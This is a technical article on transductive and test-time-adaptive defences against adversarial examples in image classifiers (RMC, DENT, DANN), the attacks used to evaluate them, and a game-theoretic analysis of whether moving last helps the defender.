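# Transductive learning as a defence against adversarial examples, and the bilevel optimisation problem it sets the attacker

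## Adversarial examples and models that learn from their test inputs

A transductive defence protects a machine-learning classifier against inputs that somebody has altered to make it fail. Most classifiers stop learning before anybody uses them, but with a transductive defence, learning resumes when the inputs arrive. The defender collects the unlabelled inputs, including any that an attacker has altered, updates or retrains the model on them, and then labels them with the resulting model. The attacker therefore has to fool a model that does not exist yet and that the altered inputs will help to create. This is a bilevel optimisation problem, and researchers expected it to make these defences hard to attack.

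### Altered inputs, and training against them

A classifier takes an input, such as a photograph, and returns one label from a fixed list. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, define an adversarial example as an altered input that lies within a small distance of the original and that the classifier labels wrongly. The largest distance the attacker may use is the perturbation budget, ε. Researchers usually measure the distance between images by the largest change to any single pixel value. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, the usual budget is 8/255, which means that no pixel value may move by more than 8 of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file, so the two pictures look the same to a person.

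Attackers find such inputs with the same calculus that trains the network. Training relies on a loss, a number that is large when the model's output is far from the correct label, and adjusts the model's weights to bring the loss down. An attacker who has the weights holds them still and adjusts the image to push the loss up. The standard procedure is projected gradient descent, or PGD:

1. Start from the original image, or from a random point within the budget.
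2. Compute the gradient, which shows for each pixel value whether raising or lowering it would increase the loss.
3. Move every pixel value a small step in the harmful direction.
4. If any value has now moved further than ε from the original, pull it back to the limit.
5. Repeat from step 2.

In symbols, with θ for the weights, y for the true label, α for the step size and Π for the pulling back:

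$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{\varepsilon}\big(x^{t} + \alpha \,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\big)$$

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, built a training method around this procedure. They looked for the weights that solve

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

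In the inner maximisation, the attacker looks for the change δ that raises the loss most. In the outer minimisation, the defender looks for weights θ that keep the average loss over the data low even under such changes. Adversarial training approximates the solution by running PGD on each batch of training images and then making an ordinary weight update on the altered images. Danskin's theorem justifies this shortcut for smooth functions and exact maxima. Neural networks meet neither condition, but the loss still fell steadily in the experiments. The formula also assumes that the defender commits to θ before the attacker responds.

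### Measuring robustness with imperfect attacks

Robust accuracy is the share of attacked inputs that the model still labels correctly. The true figure would require the worst permitted change to every image, and an attack finds only the changes it happens to find. Any measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound, as Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, point out, and a poor attack makes a model look safer than it is. The results that Mądry and colleagues give for a single CIFAR-10 network, adversarially trained at ε = 8/255, show how far the number can move while the model stays the same:

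| Attack on the same network | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 87.3% |
| One gradient step | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 45.8% |
| PGD, 7 steps, computed on a separately trained copy | 64.2% |
| PGD, 7 steps, computed on a copy trained only on unaltered images | 86.0% |

The last two rows are transfer attacks, in which the attacker computes the altered images on one model and uses them against another. These attacks need no access to the target model, and here they were much weaker than direct attacks. They matter for transductive defences because the attacker never has access to the final model but can always attack a substitute.

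Running PGD for more steps does not fix all its weaknesses. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced one failure to the usual loss function, cross-entropy. When a model assigns the correct class a probability very close to 1, the gradient of that loss rounds to zero in computer arithmetic, and PGD has no direction to follow. Rescaling the network's outputs can restore the gradient without changing any predicted labels. Croce and Hein designed a replacement loss that does not depend on the scale of the outputs. One published defence scored 89.48% under their PGD variant with cross-entropy and 0.00% under the variant with the new loss.

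Their remedy was AutoAttack, a fixed suite of four attacks with nothing to tune. Two are PGD variants that choose their own step sizes, one looks for the smallest change that flips the label, and one uses random search without gradients. An image counts as correctly labelled only if the model still labels it correctly under all four attacks. On 49 models from published defences, AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported for all but one, and the gap was more than ten percentage points for 13. AutoAttack became the standard test, and *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) describes a public leaderboard, RobustBench, that lists its results for more than 120 models.

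Croce and Hein offered AutoAttack as a minimum test and built it for static models, whose weights stay fixed after training. A model that changes at test time may therefore score well only because the suite is unsuited to it. The stronger requirement is an adaptive attack, which Athalye and colleagues define as one built after the defence is fully specified, using knowledge of how the defence works.

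### Early attempts to clean the input

Early test-time defences left the classifier unchanged and tried to remove the attacker's changes from the image. A function g processes the input and an ordinary classifier f labels the result, so the whole system computes f(g(x)). Some defences used JPEG compression for g, and others used image quilting, which rebuilds a picture from small patches of clean pictures. PixelDefend used a generative model to replace the input with a nearby image to which the model assigned a higher probability.

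Several of these functions have no usable gradient, so PGD fails, which makes the defence look robust. Athalye and colleagues called this effect obfuscated gradients and found a simple way round it, backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the real g when computing the output, but replaces it with a differentiable stand-in when computing the gradient. Since a cleaning function is supposed to change the image very little, the stand-in can be the identity function, which returns its input unchanged. The gradient is then slightly wrong at each step, but the errors matter little over many steps.

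"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" applied BPDA and related techniques to nine defences from a single 2018 conference, all of which were claimed to withstand an attacker with full access. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and the attacks broke six of these completely and one partially. PixelDefend's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from the reported 46% to 9%, and accuracy with the strongest of the image transformations fell from over 60% to zero. Adversarial training was one of the two defences whose claimed robustness held up.

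One of the broken defences resized and padded each image at random. Its designers had considered an attack covering many of the random choices but dismissed it as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over a sample of random choices at each step, and accuracy fell from 32.8% to zero. This is a reason for caution about any defence that relies on the attacker's optimisation problem being hard, because the attacker rarely has to solve it exactly.

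### Transduction

Cleaning an image leaves what the model has learned unchanged. The alternative is to let the model learn from the test inputs, an idea much older than adversarial examples. Vapnik (2006), in *Noninductive Methods of Inference*, distinguishes inductive from transductive inference. Inductive inference uses the training data to find a function that covers every possible input, and then applies it. Transductive inference uses the training data to label only certain given points, going straight "from particular to particular". Vapnik's maxim was "do not solve a more general problem as an intermediate step".

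Suppose the inputs are numbers, and there are two labelled examples, 1 in class A and 9 in class B. An inductive learner that gives each input the label of the nearer example sets its boundary at 5 before it sees any test inputs. Now a batch arrives: 1.5, 2.2, 3.0, 3.8, 4.6, 5.4, 6.1, 8.6 and 9.3. A transductive learner that puts the boundary in the widest gap, here between 6.1 and 8.6, will label 5.4 and 6.1 as A, where the inductive learner would label them B. If the batch had instead been 1.2, 2.0, 5.4, 6.3, 7.1, 8.0 and 8.8, the widest gap would have been between 2.0 and 5.4, and the same transductive learner would have labelled 5.4 as B. The label it gives an input therefore depends on the other inputs in the batch. This is useful if the grouping of the inputs reflects their classes, but it also gives whoever controls the batch some control over the boundary.

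Transduction can bring large gains on ordinary data. In *Universal Learning Technology*, Vapnik reports a drug-discovery task with 1,909 training examples and 634 test compounds, on which the inductive version of a method reached 74.5% accuracy and the transductive version 82.3%. In *Transductive Inference for Estimating Values of Functions*, Chapelle, Vapnik and Weston found that their transductive method for predicting house prices improved as the test set grew, while the inductive one was unaffected. But transduction doesn't always do better. In *Learning by Transduction* (2013, but dating from 1998), Gammerman, Vovk and Vapnik found that their transductive algorithm, which they had designed to give the best confidence estimates, made five errors in a hundred when telling handwritten 2s from 7s, while the standard inductive method made one.

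Transductive defences also appeal to defenders because they only have to classify the inputs in hand correctly, whereas a static model has to handle every permitted change to every image it might receive. If an attacker's changes leave a common trace across a batch, a model updated on that batch might pick it up. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks Learned by Transduction* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2021) describes this as the hope behind such defences, and notes that many deployed systems already label their inputs in batches.

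Vapnik's theory doesn't carry over, because it assumes that training and test points come independently from the same distribution, and an attacker deliberately breaks that assumption.

### The case against a fixed model

Goodfellow (2019), in *A Research Agenda*, took a different route to models that change. Most work on adversarial examples starts from randomly drawn images and measures how many an attacker can get misclassified. A real attacker may be free to find one error and submit it repeatedly. Suppose a CIFAR-10 classifier errs on 2% of ordinary test images, and an attacker may submit 10,000 inputs. Without altering any pixels, the attacker can find an error in about 50 tries and use the other 9,950 to repeat it, for a total error rate of 99.51%. Adversarial training doesn't help, since it generally doesn't lower the error rate on ordinary images and often raises it.

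Randomness in a fixed model helps only a little, because the attacker can look for an input that the model gets wrong more than half the time and submit it repeatedly. Goodfellow concluded that any fixed model is a "sitting duck" and that defenders would need models that keep changing after deployment. As a toy example, he proposed a classifier that remembers every input and declines to label one it has seen before, so that repeating an error gains the attacker nothing. He pointed out that an attacker with a copy of this model can still collect 10,000 different errors in private and submit each of them once, for an error rate of 100%. He hoped that later designs would change unpredictably enough to make the attacker's copy out of date, but he doubted that changing the model would be a sufficient defence by itself.

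Learning from test inputs does not automatically produce the moving target he had in mind. *Hedging predictions in machine learning* calls the line between induction and transduction "less than crisp" for plain predictions, because a method that can label any single new point already amounts to a general rule. A defence that always starts from the same weights, updates on one input at a time and uses no randomness also amounts to a general rule. It gives the same input the same label every time, so an attacker who finds an error can repeat it. To prevent this, the defence needs a memory of earlier inputs, fresh random choices, or a batch that the attacker controls only in part.

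### The basic loop

Researchers also call these methods "test-time adaptation" or "dynamic defences". Chen and colleagues put them in a common form, which in its simplest version runs as follows:

1. The defender trains a base model F on a labelled training set D.
2. The attacker takes a batch of test inputs, alters each one within the budget ε, and passes on the altered batch U′ without labels.
3. The defender runs an update procedure Γ on the batch and obtains a new model, F* = Γ(F, D, U′).
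4. The new model F* labels the inputs in U′, and robust accuracy is the share it gets right.

Step 3 uses the altered batch U′ to update the model, and step 4 uses the same batch as the test. If Γ returns F regardless of U′, the loop reduces to the usual attack on a static model.

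## How defences update a model on test inputs

The update procedure Γ ranges from a small adjustment to complete retraining. Runtime masking and cleansing (RMC) fine-tunes the whole network for each input and keeps the changes for later inputs. Defensive entropy minimisation (DENT) adjusts a small share of the weights for each batch and then discards the adjustments. Domain-adversarial neural networks (DANN), a method from research on natural changes in data, require training a new network for every batch. Test inputs arrive without labels, so each method must train on some other signal, and the choice of signal determines what the method assumes about attacked inputs.

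### RMC: fine-tuning on similar training examples

Adversarial training can't simply continue on test inputs, because its attack step raises the loss for the true label, which the defender doesn't have. In *Adversarial Robustness via Runtime Masking and Cleansing*, Wu, Yuan and Wu (2020) first considered instead finding labelled training images that resemble the test input, attacking those, and training on them. This goes wrong when the test input is itself an adversarial example. In their illustration, the nearest neighbours of an attacked photograph of an automobile were mostly trucks. They measured distance in the network's internal features, which the attack had moved towards trucks, so training on these neighbours would reinforce the mistake.

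Their solution was to attack the training images in advance. Before deployment, the defender builds a store D′ that holds the clean training images and attacked versions of them, all with their true labels. For CIFAR-10 the store held four attacked images for every clean one. When a test input x̂ arrives, RMC proceeds as follows:

1. Compute the features of x̂ at a deep layer of the network and find the K nearest examples in the store. K was 1,024 for CIFAR-10 and 2,048 for ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs.
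2. Set aside the nearest fifth of these examples for validation. Fine-tune the network's weights on the rest until the loss on the validation examples stops falling.
3. Label x̂ with the fine-tuned weights.
4. Train a little more on ordinary clean images, since the neighbours were not a representative sample, and keep the resulting weights as the starting point for the next input.

The loss in step 2 is the ordinary classification loss over the neighbours, written N′(x̂):

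$$\min_{\theta} \sum_{(x,y)\in N'(\hat{x})} L(\theta, x, y)$$

The test input selects the training examples but never enters the loss itself.

The name refers to two reasons why this might work. "Cleansing" means that fine-tuning makes the network rely less on the misleading patterns that an attack exploits. An attacked image of a dog may end up near cats in the network's features, and an attacked ship near trucks, so the neighbourhood of any attacked input contains examples with many different true labels. The patterns that put them there therefore no longer predict the label. "Masking" means that the attacker computes gradients on weights that the defender has since changed. Wu and colleagues accepted that RMC was a form of gradient masking, a family of defences with a poor record, but argued that an attacker would struggle to simulate it because the masking keeps changing as new inputs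 arrive.

The first tests of RMC used only adversarial images that the attacker had computed on the network's pre-deployment weights. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, PGD reduced an ordinarily trained network to 6.7% accuracy, and RMC brought it back to 87.5%. RMC also raised accuracy on unaltered images from 83.3% to 89.3%. On an adversarially trained network, it raised accuracy under PGD from 44.3% to 80.7%. On ImageNet, where the attacker aimed for particular wrong labels at the same budget, RMC raised accuracy from 8.5% to 62.4%.

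The defender had also filled the store with examples of the same attack that the attacker then used. Wu and colleagues tested how much this mattered by building a store from every attack except the one in use. Accuracy under PGD hardly changed, at 85.8%. It fell from 85.3% to 63.1% under an attack that takes a single gradient step, and from 88.6% to 66.7% under JSMA, which selects individual pixels to change. RMC therefore relies on the stored examples resembling the attacker's, more heavily for some attacks than for others.

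They also designed their own attacks on RMC. One altered the test input so that few of its neighbours belonged to the correct class, and RMC still scored 75.4%. Another, PGD-Skip, reduced accuracy to 14.9% by assuming that the attacker had seen every earlier input and could compute the attack on the network as RMC had updated it so far. They considered this attack impractical because other people's inputs would normally arrive after the attacker computed the attack and before the attacker submitted it. They measured how much such a gap would help the defence using RMC+, a variant that recomputes some of the stored attacks with the latest weights. When the attacker knew the first 50 inputs, accuracy in one configuration was 19.3% with no gap, 51.0% after 50 intervening inputs and 63.7% after 100.

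A further experiment by Wu and colleagues helps to separate masking from cleansing. They switched off fine-tuning for the current input, kept the changes accumulated from earlier inputs, and let the attacker use the current weights. Accuracy under PGD rose from 6.7% at the start to 26.2% after 5,000 inputs. Fine-tuning on earlier inputs had therefore made the network somewhat more robust, but most of the 87.5% depended on fine-tuning for the current input or on the attacker using old weights.

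### DENT: making predictions more confident

DENT needs no stored examples. Wang, Ju and colleagues (2021), in *Fighting Gradients with Gradients*, started from the fact that an attack pushes an input across the boundary between two classes, and proposed to push predictions away from such boundaries. They measured closeness to a boundary by entropy. If p_c is the probability that the network gives to class c, the entropy is

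$$H(p) = -\sum_{c} p_c \log p_c$$

The entropy of the network's prediction is zero when the network puts all the probability on one class and largest when it spreads the probability equally over all classes. The defender can compute the entropy without knowing the true label.

The method adapts *Tent* (2020), which handles natural corruptions of images, and updates the same weights. Many image networks contain batch-normalisation layers, which rescale each channel of internal features to a standard mean and spread, then multiply it by a scale γ and add a shift β. Tent changes only γ and β, a small fraction of all the weights. Researchers still use this approach, and *MixTTA* (2026) explains that freezing the other weights avoids overfitting and "catastrophic collapse".

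Tent, the method DENT is modelled on, by default labels each batch before updating the network, so each update helps only with later batches, and the changes accumulate. DENT updates the network before labelling a batch and restores the original weights before the next one. Wang and colleagues stressed that this gives the defender the last move. An attacker who improves an image step by step computes each step on the network as DENT adapted it to the previous version of the image, but DENT adapts the network again before labelling the new version.

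There are two versions of the defence, and the best-known figures belong to the second. Plain DENT uses one set of γ and β for the whole batch, takes 30 gradient steps and minimises entropy alone. DENT+ gives every input its own γ and β, takes six steps, and adds a term to the loss that favours a spread of classes across the batch. Chen and colleagues write the loss out in full when they test the defence. In an equivalent form, for a batch of b inputs with predicted probabilities p₁ to p_b and average p̄, it is

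$$\min_{\gamma_1,\beta_1,\ldots,\gamma_b,\beta_b}\;\; \frac{1}{b}\sum_{i=1}^{b} H(p_i) \;-\; H(\bar{p})$$

The first term is small when the network is confident about each input. The second lowers the loss when the average prediction covers many classes. Suppose there are ten classes. If the network labels every input a cat with complete certainty, both terms are zero, and so is the loss. If it gives every class a probability of one tenth for every input, the terms cancel and the loss is again zero. The loss reaches its minimum of −log 10, about −2.3, when the network is certain about each input and the inputs divide equally among the classes. Liang, Hu and Feng (2020), in *Do We Really Need to Access the Source Data?*, used the same loss to adapt models to new kinds of data, and included the second term to rule out giving every input the same label.

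Neither term uses the true label, which is the main weakness of the idea. Liang and colleagues give the example of an input from the second of five classes, to which the network assigns probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. Making this prediction more confident may push the probability of the first class, which is wrong, to 1. If an attack has already made the network almost certain of a wrong label, the entropy and its gradient are close to zero, so the update can do little to correct the prediction. DENT therefore assumes that attacked inputs still lie near a decision boundary and that a small adjustment to the model will restore the correct predictions. The spread term also assumes that the true classes in the batch are fairly balanced. This holds for random batches of CIFAR-10 but may not hold for an ordinary stream of photographs.

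Wang and colleagues added both versions to published, adversarially trained networks and ran AutoAttack at ε = 8/255 on CIFAR-10. Their results for three of these networks were:

| Network | Unaltered images | Attacked, no DENT | Attacked, DENT | Attacked, DENT+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 89.6% | 59.5% | 74.7% | 82.3% |
| B | 83.3% | 43.2% | 52.3% | 71.8% |
| C | 88.0% | 41.4% | 47.6% | 64.4% |

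The claimed gains of more than 20 percentage points are for DENT+. With these scores, it would have led the RobustBench leaderboard by more than 15 points, but the leaderboard's rules excluded defences that optimise at test time.

DENT was also tested on networks without adversarial training, against a much smaller perturbation budget of 1.5/255. In these tests it also adjusted a blur applied to the input, using the same entropy loss to set the blur's strength. Ten steps with both components raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 8.8% to 45.4%. A fixed blur gave 37.6% and reduced accuracy on unaltered images more.

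Plain DENT did better with smaller batches, contrary to the usual hope that transduction benefits from more inputs. On an adversarially trained network that scored 43.8% without the defence, DENT with the normalisation means and variances fixed reached 49.3% in batches of 256, 61.9% in batches of 16 and 70.4% when each input came alone. This helps to explain why DENT+ gained so much from using separate weights for each input. *Fighting Gradients with Gradients* reports a similar result for mixed batches, where a single attacked image among 15 clean ones was labelled correctly 62.4% of the time, against 47.6% when nine tenths of the batch was attacked. The suggested explanation is that the clean images already have low entropy, so the attacked one largely determines the update.

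David Wagner, a co-author of the DENT paper, had also co-written the work on obfuscated gradients. The paper argues that DENT is not another case of obfuscated gradients, because its update involves no randomness, causes no numerical instability, and improves robustness even after a single step. Wang and colleagues also computed attacks on the original static network and submitted the resulting images to DENT. On an adversarially trained network, plain DENT labelled 50.0% of these correctly, compared with 42.0% for the static network, which they took as evidence that the defender benefits from moving last. The same test on an ordinarily trained network, at the smaller budget, gave 82.5%. When AutoAttack ran on the adapting network instead, the figure was 21.2%, so the result for that network depended heavily on whether the attack was computed on the static or the adapting version.

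### DANN: making the attacked batch resemble the training data

*Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (Ganin, Ustinova et al., 2015) describes a way to train a classifier on labelled data from one source, such as film reviews, so that it works on unlabelled data from another, such as book reviews. The method was not designed with an attacker in mind. Its network has a feature extractor that turns the input into internal features, a label predictor that assigns a class from those features, and a discriminator that predicts from the same features which source the input came from. Training makes the discriminator as accurate as possible while changing the feature extractor so that the discriminator fails. If this succeeds, inputs from both sources have similar features, and a label predictor that works on one source should also work on the other.

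Chen, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Adversarial Robustness via Transductive Learning*, proposed using this as a defence, with the clean training set D as the labelled source and the attacked batch U′ as the unlabelled one. With θ_f, θ_y and θ_d for the weights of the extractor, the predictor and the discriminator, the objective is

$$E = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i\in D} L_y^{\,i}(\theta_f,\theta_y) \;-\; \lambda\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i\in D} L_d^{\,i}(\theta_f,\theta_d) + \frac{1}{n'}\sum_{j\in U'} L_d^{\,j}(\theta_f,\theta_d)\right)$$

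L_y is the loss on the class labels, which the defender has only for D. L_d is the discriminator's loss, which needs no class labels and so is computed on both sets, of sizes n and n′. Training minimises E over θ_f and θ_y and maximises it over θ_d. One ordinary training run does both, because a "gradient reversal layer" between the extractor and the discriminator leaves the features unchanged in the forward pass and flips the sign of the gradient in the backward pass. The weight λ sets how much the matching counts. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, Chen and colleagues raised λ gradually from 0 to 1 over 100 passes through the data, so that the network could first learn to classify.

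The defender trains a new network in this way for every attacked batch, labels the batch with it, and then discards it. This is appealing because the discriminator can detect whatever trace the attacker's changes leave in the features, and the extractor then learns to remove it. The defender doesn't have to specify the attack beforehand, unlike when building RMC's store.

The theory behind DANN also shows where this could fail. Ganin and colleagues rely on a theorem that bounds the error on the new data by the sum of three main terms, plus others that shrink as the samples grow. The three are the error on the labelled data, a measure of how easily a classifier can tell the labelled data from the new data, and the lowest combined error that any single classifier could achieve on both. Training can reduce the first two, but it can't guarantee that the third is small, because that depends on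 whether one classifier can label both clean and attacked images well.

Even when such a classifier exists, matching the two sets as a whole doesn't ensure that each class in one lines up with the same class in the other. If an attacker has made the dogs in the batch resemble cats and the cats resemble dogs, an extractor that places the attacked dogs among the training cats may still leave the discriminator unable to distinguish the two sets, because the discriminator isn't given class labels. There is some reason to expect classes to keep their relative positions under natural changes, such as a move from films to books, but an attacker chooses changes that disturb those positions.

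DANN nevertheless gave some robustness to transfer attacks. In their 2021 proposal, Chen and colleagues reported 54.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under a PGD transfer attack at ε = 8/255. In a later evaluation, they obtained 60.5% under transferred PGD and 66.6% under transferred AutoAttack, although the network had never trained on a labelled adversarial example. In both papers, they also broke the defence with stronger attacks of their own.

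### How the designs differ

| | RMC | DENT | DANN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Updates on | One input at a time | A batch, of 128 in the main tests | The whole attacked batch |
| Weights changed | All | Batch-normalisation scale and shift only | All, trained from scratch |
| Loss | Classification loss on stored neighbours | Entropy; DENT+ adds a spread of classes | Classification loss on clean data, plus matching of features |
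| Memory between rounds | The changed weights | None | None |
| Extra data needed at test time | Clean and attacked training images with labels | None | Clean training images with labels |

These choices determine how one test input can affect the label of another. In RMC, earlier inputs affect the labels of later ones through the weights that the defender keeps. In DENT+, each input has its own adjustable weights, so if the normalisation statistics are fixed, the inputs in a batch affect each other only through the spread term. In DANN, every input in the batch affects the weights of the whole network.

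The first results are hard to compare because they came from different kinds of attack. The main DENT figures come from running AutoAttack on the network while it adapted, whereas those for RMC and DANN come from transfer attacks. The static network of Mądry and colleagues did about as well as RMC and far better than DANN against a transfer attack from an ordinarily trained copy, though the networks and attack settings were not identical.

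## Who moves last, and what each side knows

The DENT paper argued that a defender benefits from moving last. The size of this benefit depends on what the attacker knows beforehand and what the defender can learn from unlabelled inputs. Chen and colleagues made these conditions explicit by describing the contest as a game with a fixed order of play.

### A game of one round

The game follows the basic loop of training, attack, update and labelling. The training set D and the test set V are random samples from the same distribution. The attacker knows the base model F, the update procedure Γ, D, and V with its true labels. The defender receives only the altered inputs U′ from V, without labels, and computes F* = Γ(F, D, U′). A referee who has the true labels then counts the errors F* makes on U′. Errors on any other input don't count. Because V is a random sample, the game doesn't cover an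 attacker who finds one error and submits it thousands of times.

### Games of many rounds

Real systems label one batch after another, which raises three questions that a single round does not settle. Chen and colleagues found that earlier work often left the answers unstated.

One question is whether the defender has private randomness. Most training procedures make random choices, such as the initial weights of the network. If the defender makes these choices after the inputs arrive, the attacker knows how they will be made but not their outcome. Croce and colleagues also assume this, denying the attacker access to the state of the random number generator. The attacker can still run the training procedure Γ privately with other random choices and look for inputs that fool most of the resulting models.

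Keeping random choices secret has often protected models less than it seemed to. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) warns that even an exponentially large set of random choices may not make attacks exponentially harder, because an input that fools the model under a moderate number of them often fools it under new ones too. Croce and colleagues fixed the random seed of one test-time defence, and its accuracy fell only from 58.4% to 56.4%. According to *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023), the randomised defences it studied were no less robust when made deterministic. *Reliability-Guided Adaptive Ensembling for Robust Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) used an attack that averages over random augmentations to test a defence that relies on them, and claimed robustness only to transfer attacks. Retraining a network from new random weights might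 hide more than these methods do, since the resulting models could differ more from one another.

A defender who carries weights or stored inputs from one round to the next has a state, which the attacker may or may not see. Since the attacker knows the original model and Γ, the state stays hidden only if it depends on private randomness or on other people's inputs. In their earlier proposal, Chen and colleagues attacked RMC on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network. Their strongest attack reduced accuracy to 39.6% when the attacker had to simulate the defender's updates, and to 16.8% when the attacker had the real weights after 100 inputs, although the two tests also differed in other ways.

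Chen and colleagues class PGD-Skip as non-adaptive, even though the attacker can see the state, because it ignores the update that RMC will make for the next input.

An attacker's control over the order of the inputs can vary a lot, as two of Goodfellow's examples suggest. Somebody who uploads fake images from several anonymous accounts could hold them back and choose their order, but somebody trying to fool face recognition at a guarded entrance could hardly do so.

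The order of images affects DENT+, whose loss favours a spread of classes within each batch, but not a static model. For each of seven adversarially trained networks, Chen and colleagues collected up to 256 attacked images at a time, sorted them by class and sent them on in batches of 128, so that each batch held only about half of the ten classes. Sorting lowered the accuracy of DENT+ by 2.7 to 6.4 percentage points on images that AutoAttack had computed against the static networks. Their own strongest attacks left DENT+ within three points of the static networks when the images came in their natural order, but 2.5 to 7.7 points below them when the images were sorted.

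### What a second mover can gain

Imagine a defender who sees the altered inputs together with their true labels and only then chooses a model. This defender can't do worse than one who has to choose first, because the first defender's model is still available. Write V′ for the altered inputs with their labels, and L for the share of them that a model gets wrong. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_{V}\Big[\max_{V'}\,\min_{F}\,L(F,V')\Big]\;\le\;\min_{F}\;\mathbb{E}_{V}\Big[\max_{V'}\,L(F,V')\Big]$$

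On the left, the attacker alters the test set and the defender then picks the best model for the altered set. On the right, the defender picks a single model for all test sets and the attacker responds to it. Chen and colleagues derive this relation from the max-min inequality, a standard result in game theory. Part of the gap between the two sides would exist even without an attack, because the defender on the left could still fit a separate model to every test set.

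*Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which the gap is large. Inputs are points on a line. Half are labelled negative and sit at 0, and the other half are labelled positive and are split equally between −1 and +1. The attacker may move any point by up to 1. The defender has two classifiers. "Left" classifies points below −½ as positive, and "Right" classifies points above +½ as positive.

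The attacker moves every positive to 0, where both classifiers get it wrong, and then has to decide where to send the negatives. The share of points that each classifier mislabels is:

| | Negatives go to −1 | Negatives go to +1 |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 1 | ½ |
| Right | ½ | 1 |

If the defender chooses first, the attacker picks the column with the 1 and every point gets the wrong label, whereas the loss is only ½ if the defender chooses second. In every cell, one player would do better by switching. In the terms of *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* (2020), the game has no pure Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices that are each the best response to the other.

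A defender who has to commit first can recover half of the difference by choosing at random. The defender announces that a coin toss will decide between Left and Right, and tosses the coin after the attacker has moved. Wherever the attacker puts the negatives, the defender labels them correctly with probability ½, so the expected loss is ¾. This needs private randomness but no learning from the test inputs.

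The attacker can use the same trick against a defender who moves second. If half of the negatives go each way, both classifiers mislabel ¾ of the points, and seeing the attack gives the defender no reason to prefer either. More generally, Meunier and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions on the loss, the order of play does not affect the value of the game once both sides may randomise. But in their game, a defender who moves second responds to the attacker's distribution of altered inputs, whereas a transductive defender sees the actual batch and may be able to fit it more closely.

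### The missing labels

The defender in this example could do even better with a wider choice of classifiers. A rule that calls 0 positive and everything else negative would label all the attacked points correctly. Chen and colleagues argue that such a rule is always available if the class of models is rich enough. They take a class with infinite VC dimension, which means there is no limit to the number of points it can label in every possible way. They conclude that the left-hand side of the inequality is zero, so for each attacked batch there is a model that labels every point correctly.

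The defender may be unable to find that model, because the minimum on the left is over the loss on the true labels, which the defender doesn't have. Suppose dogs sit at −1 and cats at +1, both are equally common, and the attacker moves every input to 0. For a test set of one image, a model that gives the point 0 that image's true label is perfect. But a real defender sees the same 0 whether the image showed a dog or a cat, so it will be wrong half of the time, which is no better than a static model can do.

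If the test set contains one dog and one cat, both end up at 0, so no model can label both correctly. The claim about rich classes therefore also requires that inputs with different labels stay apart and that the class can fit the points the attacker produces.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the value of the game does not establish whether a good defence algorithm exists, since a real algorithm has only unlabelled inputs to work with. Even among real algorithms, the best transductive defence is at least as good as the best static one, because the defender can always ignore the batch and use the static model. But a particular update may still do harm, as DENT+ did on sorted batches.

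Moving last may also not help a defender with too little computing power. *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024) defines a "transferable attack" as a batch of inputs on which every defender with computing power below a certain limit makes many errors, even though it sees the batch before answering. These defenders also cannot reliably tell the batch from ordinary inputs.

### Retraining on one input at a time

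Suppose now that Γ is deterministic, keeps no state and receives a single input x. The whole procedure of updating the model on x and then labelling x can be written as

$$g(x) = \big[\Gamma(F, D, x)\big](x)$$

F, D and Γ are fixed before the attack, so g is an ordinary static classifier, although a slow one. The attacker knows everything that goes into g and can work out the defender's answer to any candidate input before sending it. The best attack on the defence is therefore the best attack on g, and in principle the defender gains nothing by moving last.

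Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2021), in *Transductive Robust Learning Guarantees*, give the matching result in learning theory. They turn a transductive method into a static classifier by running the method separately on each input. This classifier has the same expected robust error as the original method has on test sets of size one.

The function g may still be more robust than F, because it might compute something that no single setting of F's weights could. But that would be an advantage of g as a static classifier, and it would have to hold up against the attacks that static classifiers face. The equivalence is also relevant to a theorem by Chen and colleagues that transduction has a strict advantage with only one test input. Its proof treats the attacker's change as independent of some training examples that the defender sets aside, although in their game the attacker knows the whole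 training set.

DENT fits the description when it processes one image at a time with fixed normalisation statistics. In that form it did far better under AutoAttack than the static network, so either g was the better classifier or AutoAttack missed many of g's errors.

Croce and colleagues examined a defence for which the second explanation is clearly right. The defence alters an image in two gradient steps to make a static model more confident of the label it already gives. Apart from rare numerical accidents, this can't change the label, so g and the static model agree almost everywhere. Yet the defence's reported robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 79.2%. Croce and colleagues ran an attack that uses only the predicted labels, and it reduced both the defence and the static model to 66.6%. Adversarial images computed on the static model reduced both to 63.7%. The apparent gain came from the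 attacker's difficulty in following gradients through the added steps. Retraining may cause the same difficulty on a larger scale, because the attacker would have to follow gradients through a whole training run.

If Γ makes fresh, private random choices but still keeps no state and handles one input at a time, it is still equivalent to a static classifier, though one that answers at random with fixed probabilities. Any benefit comes from the attacker not knowing the outcome of those choices, as with the coin toss between Left and Right. A hidden state has a similar effect, since the attacker has to guess which of several functions the defender is currently using.

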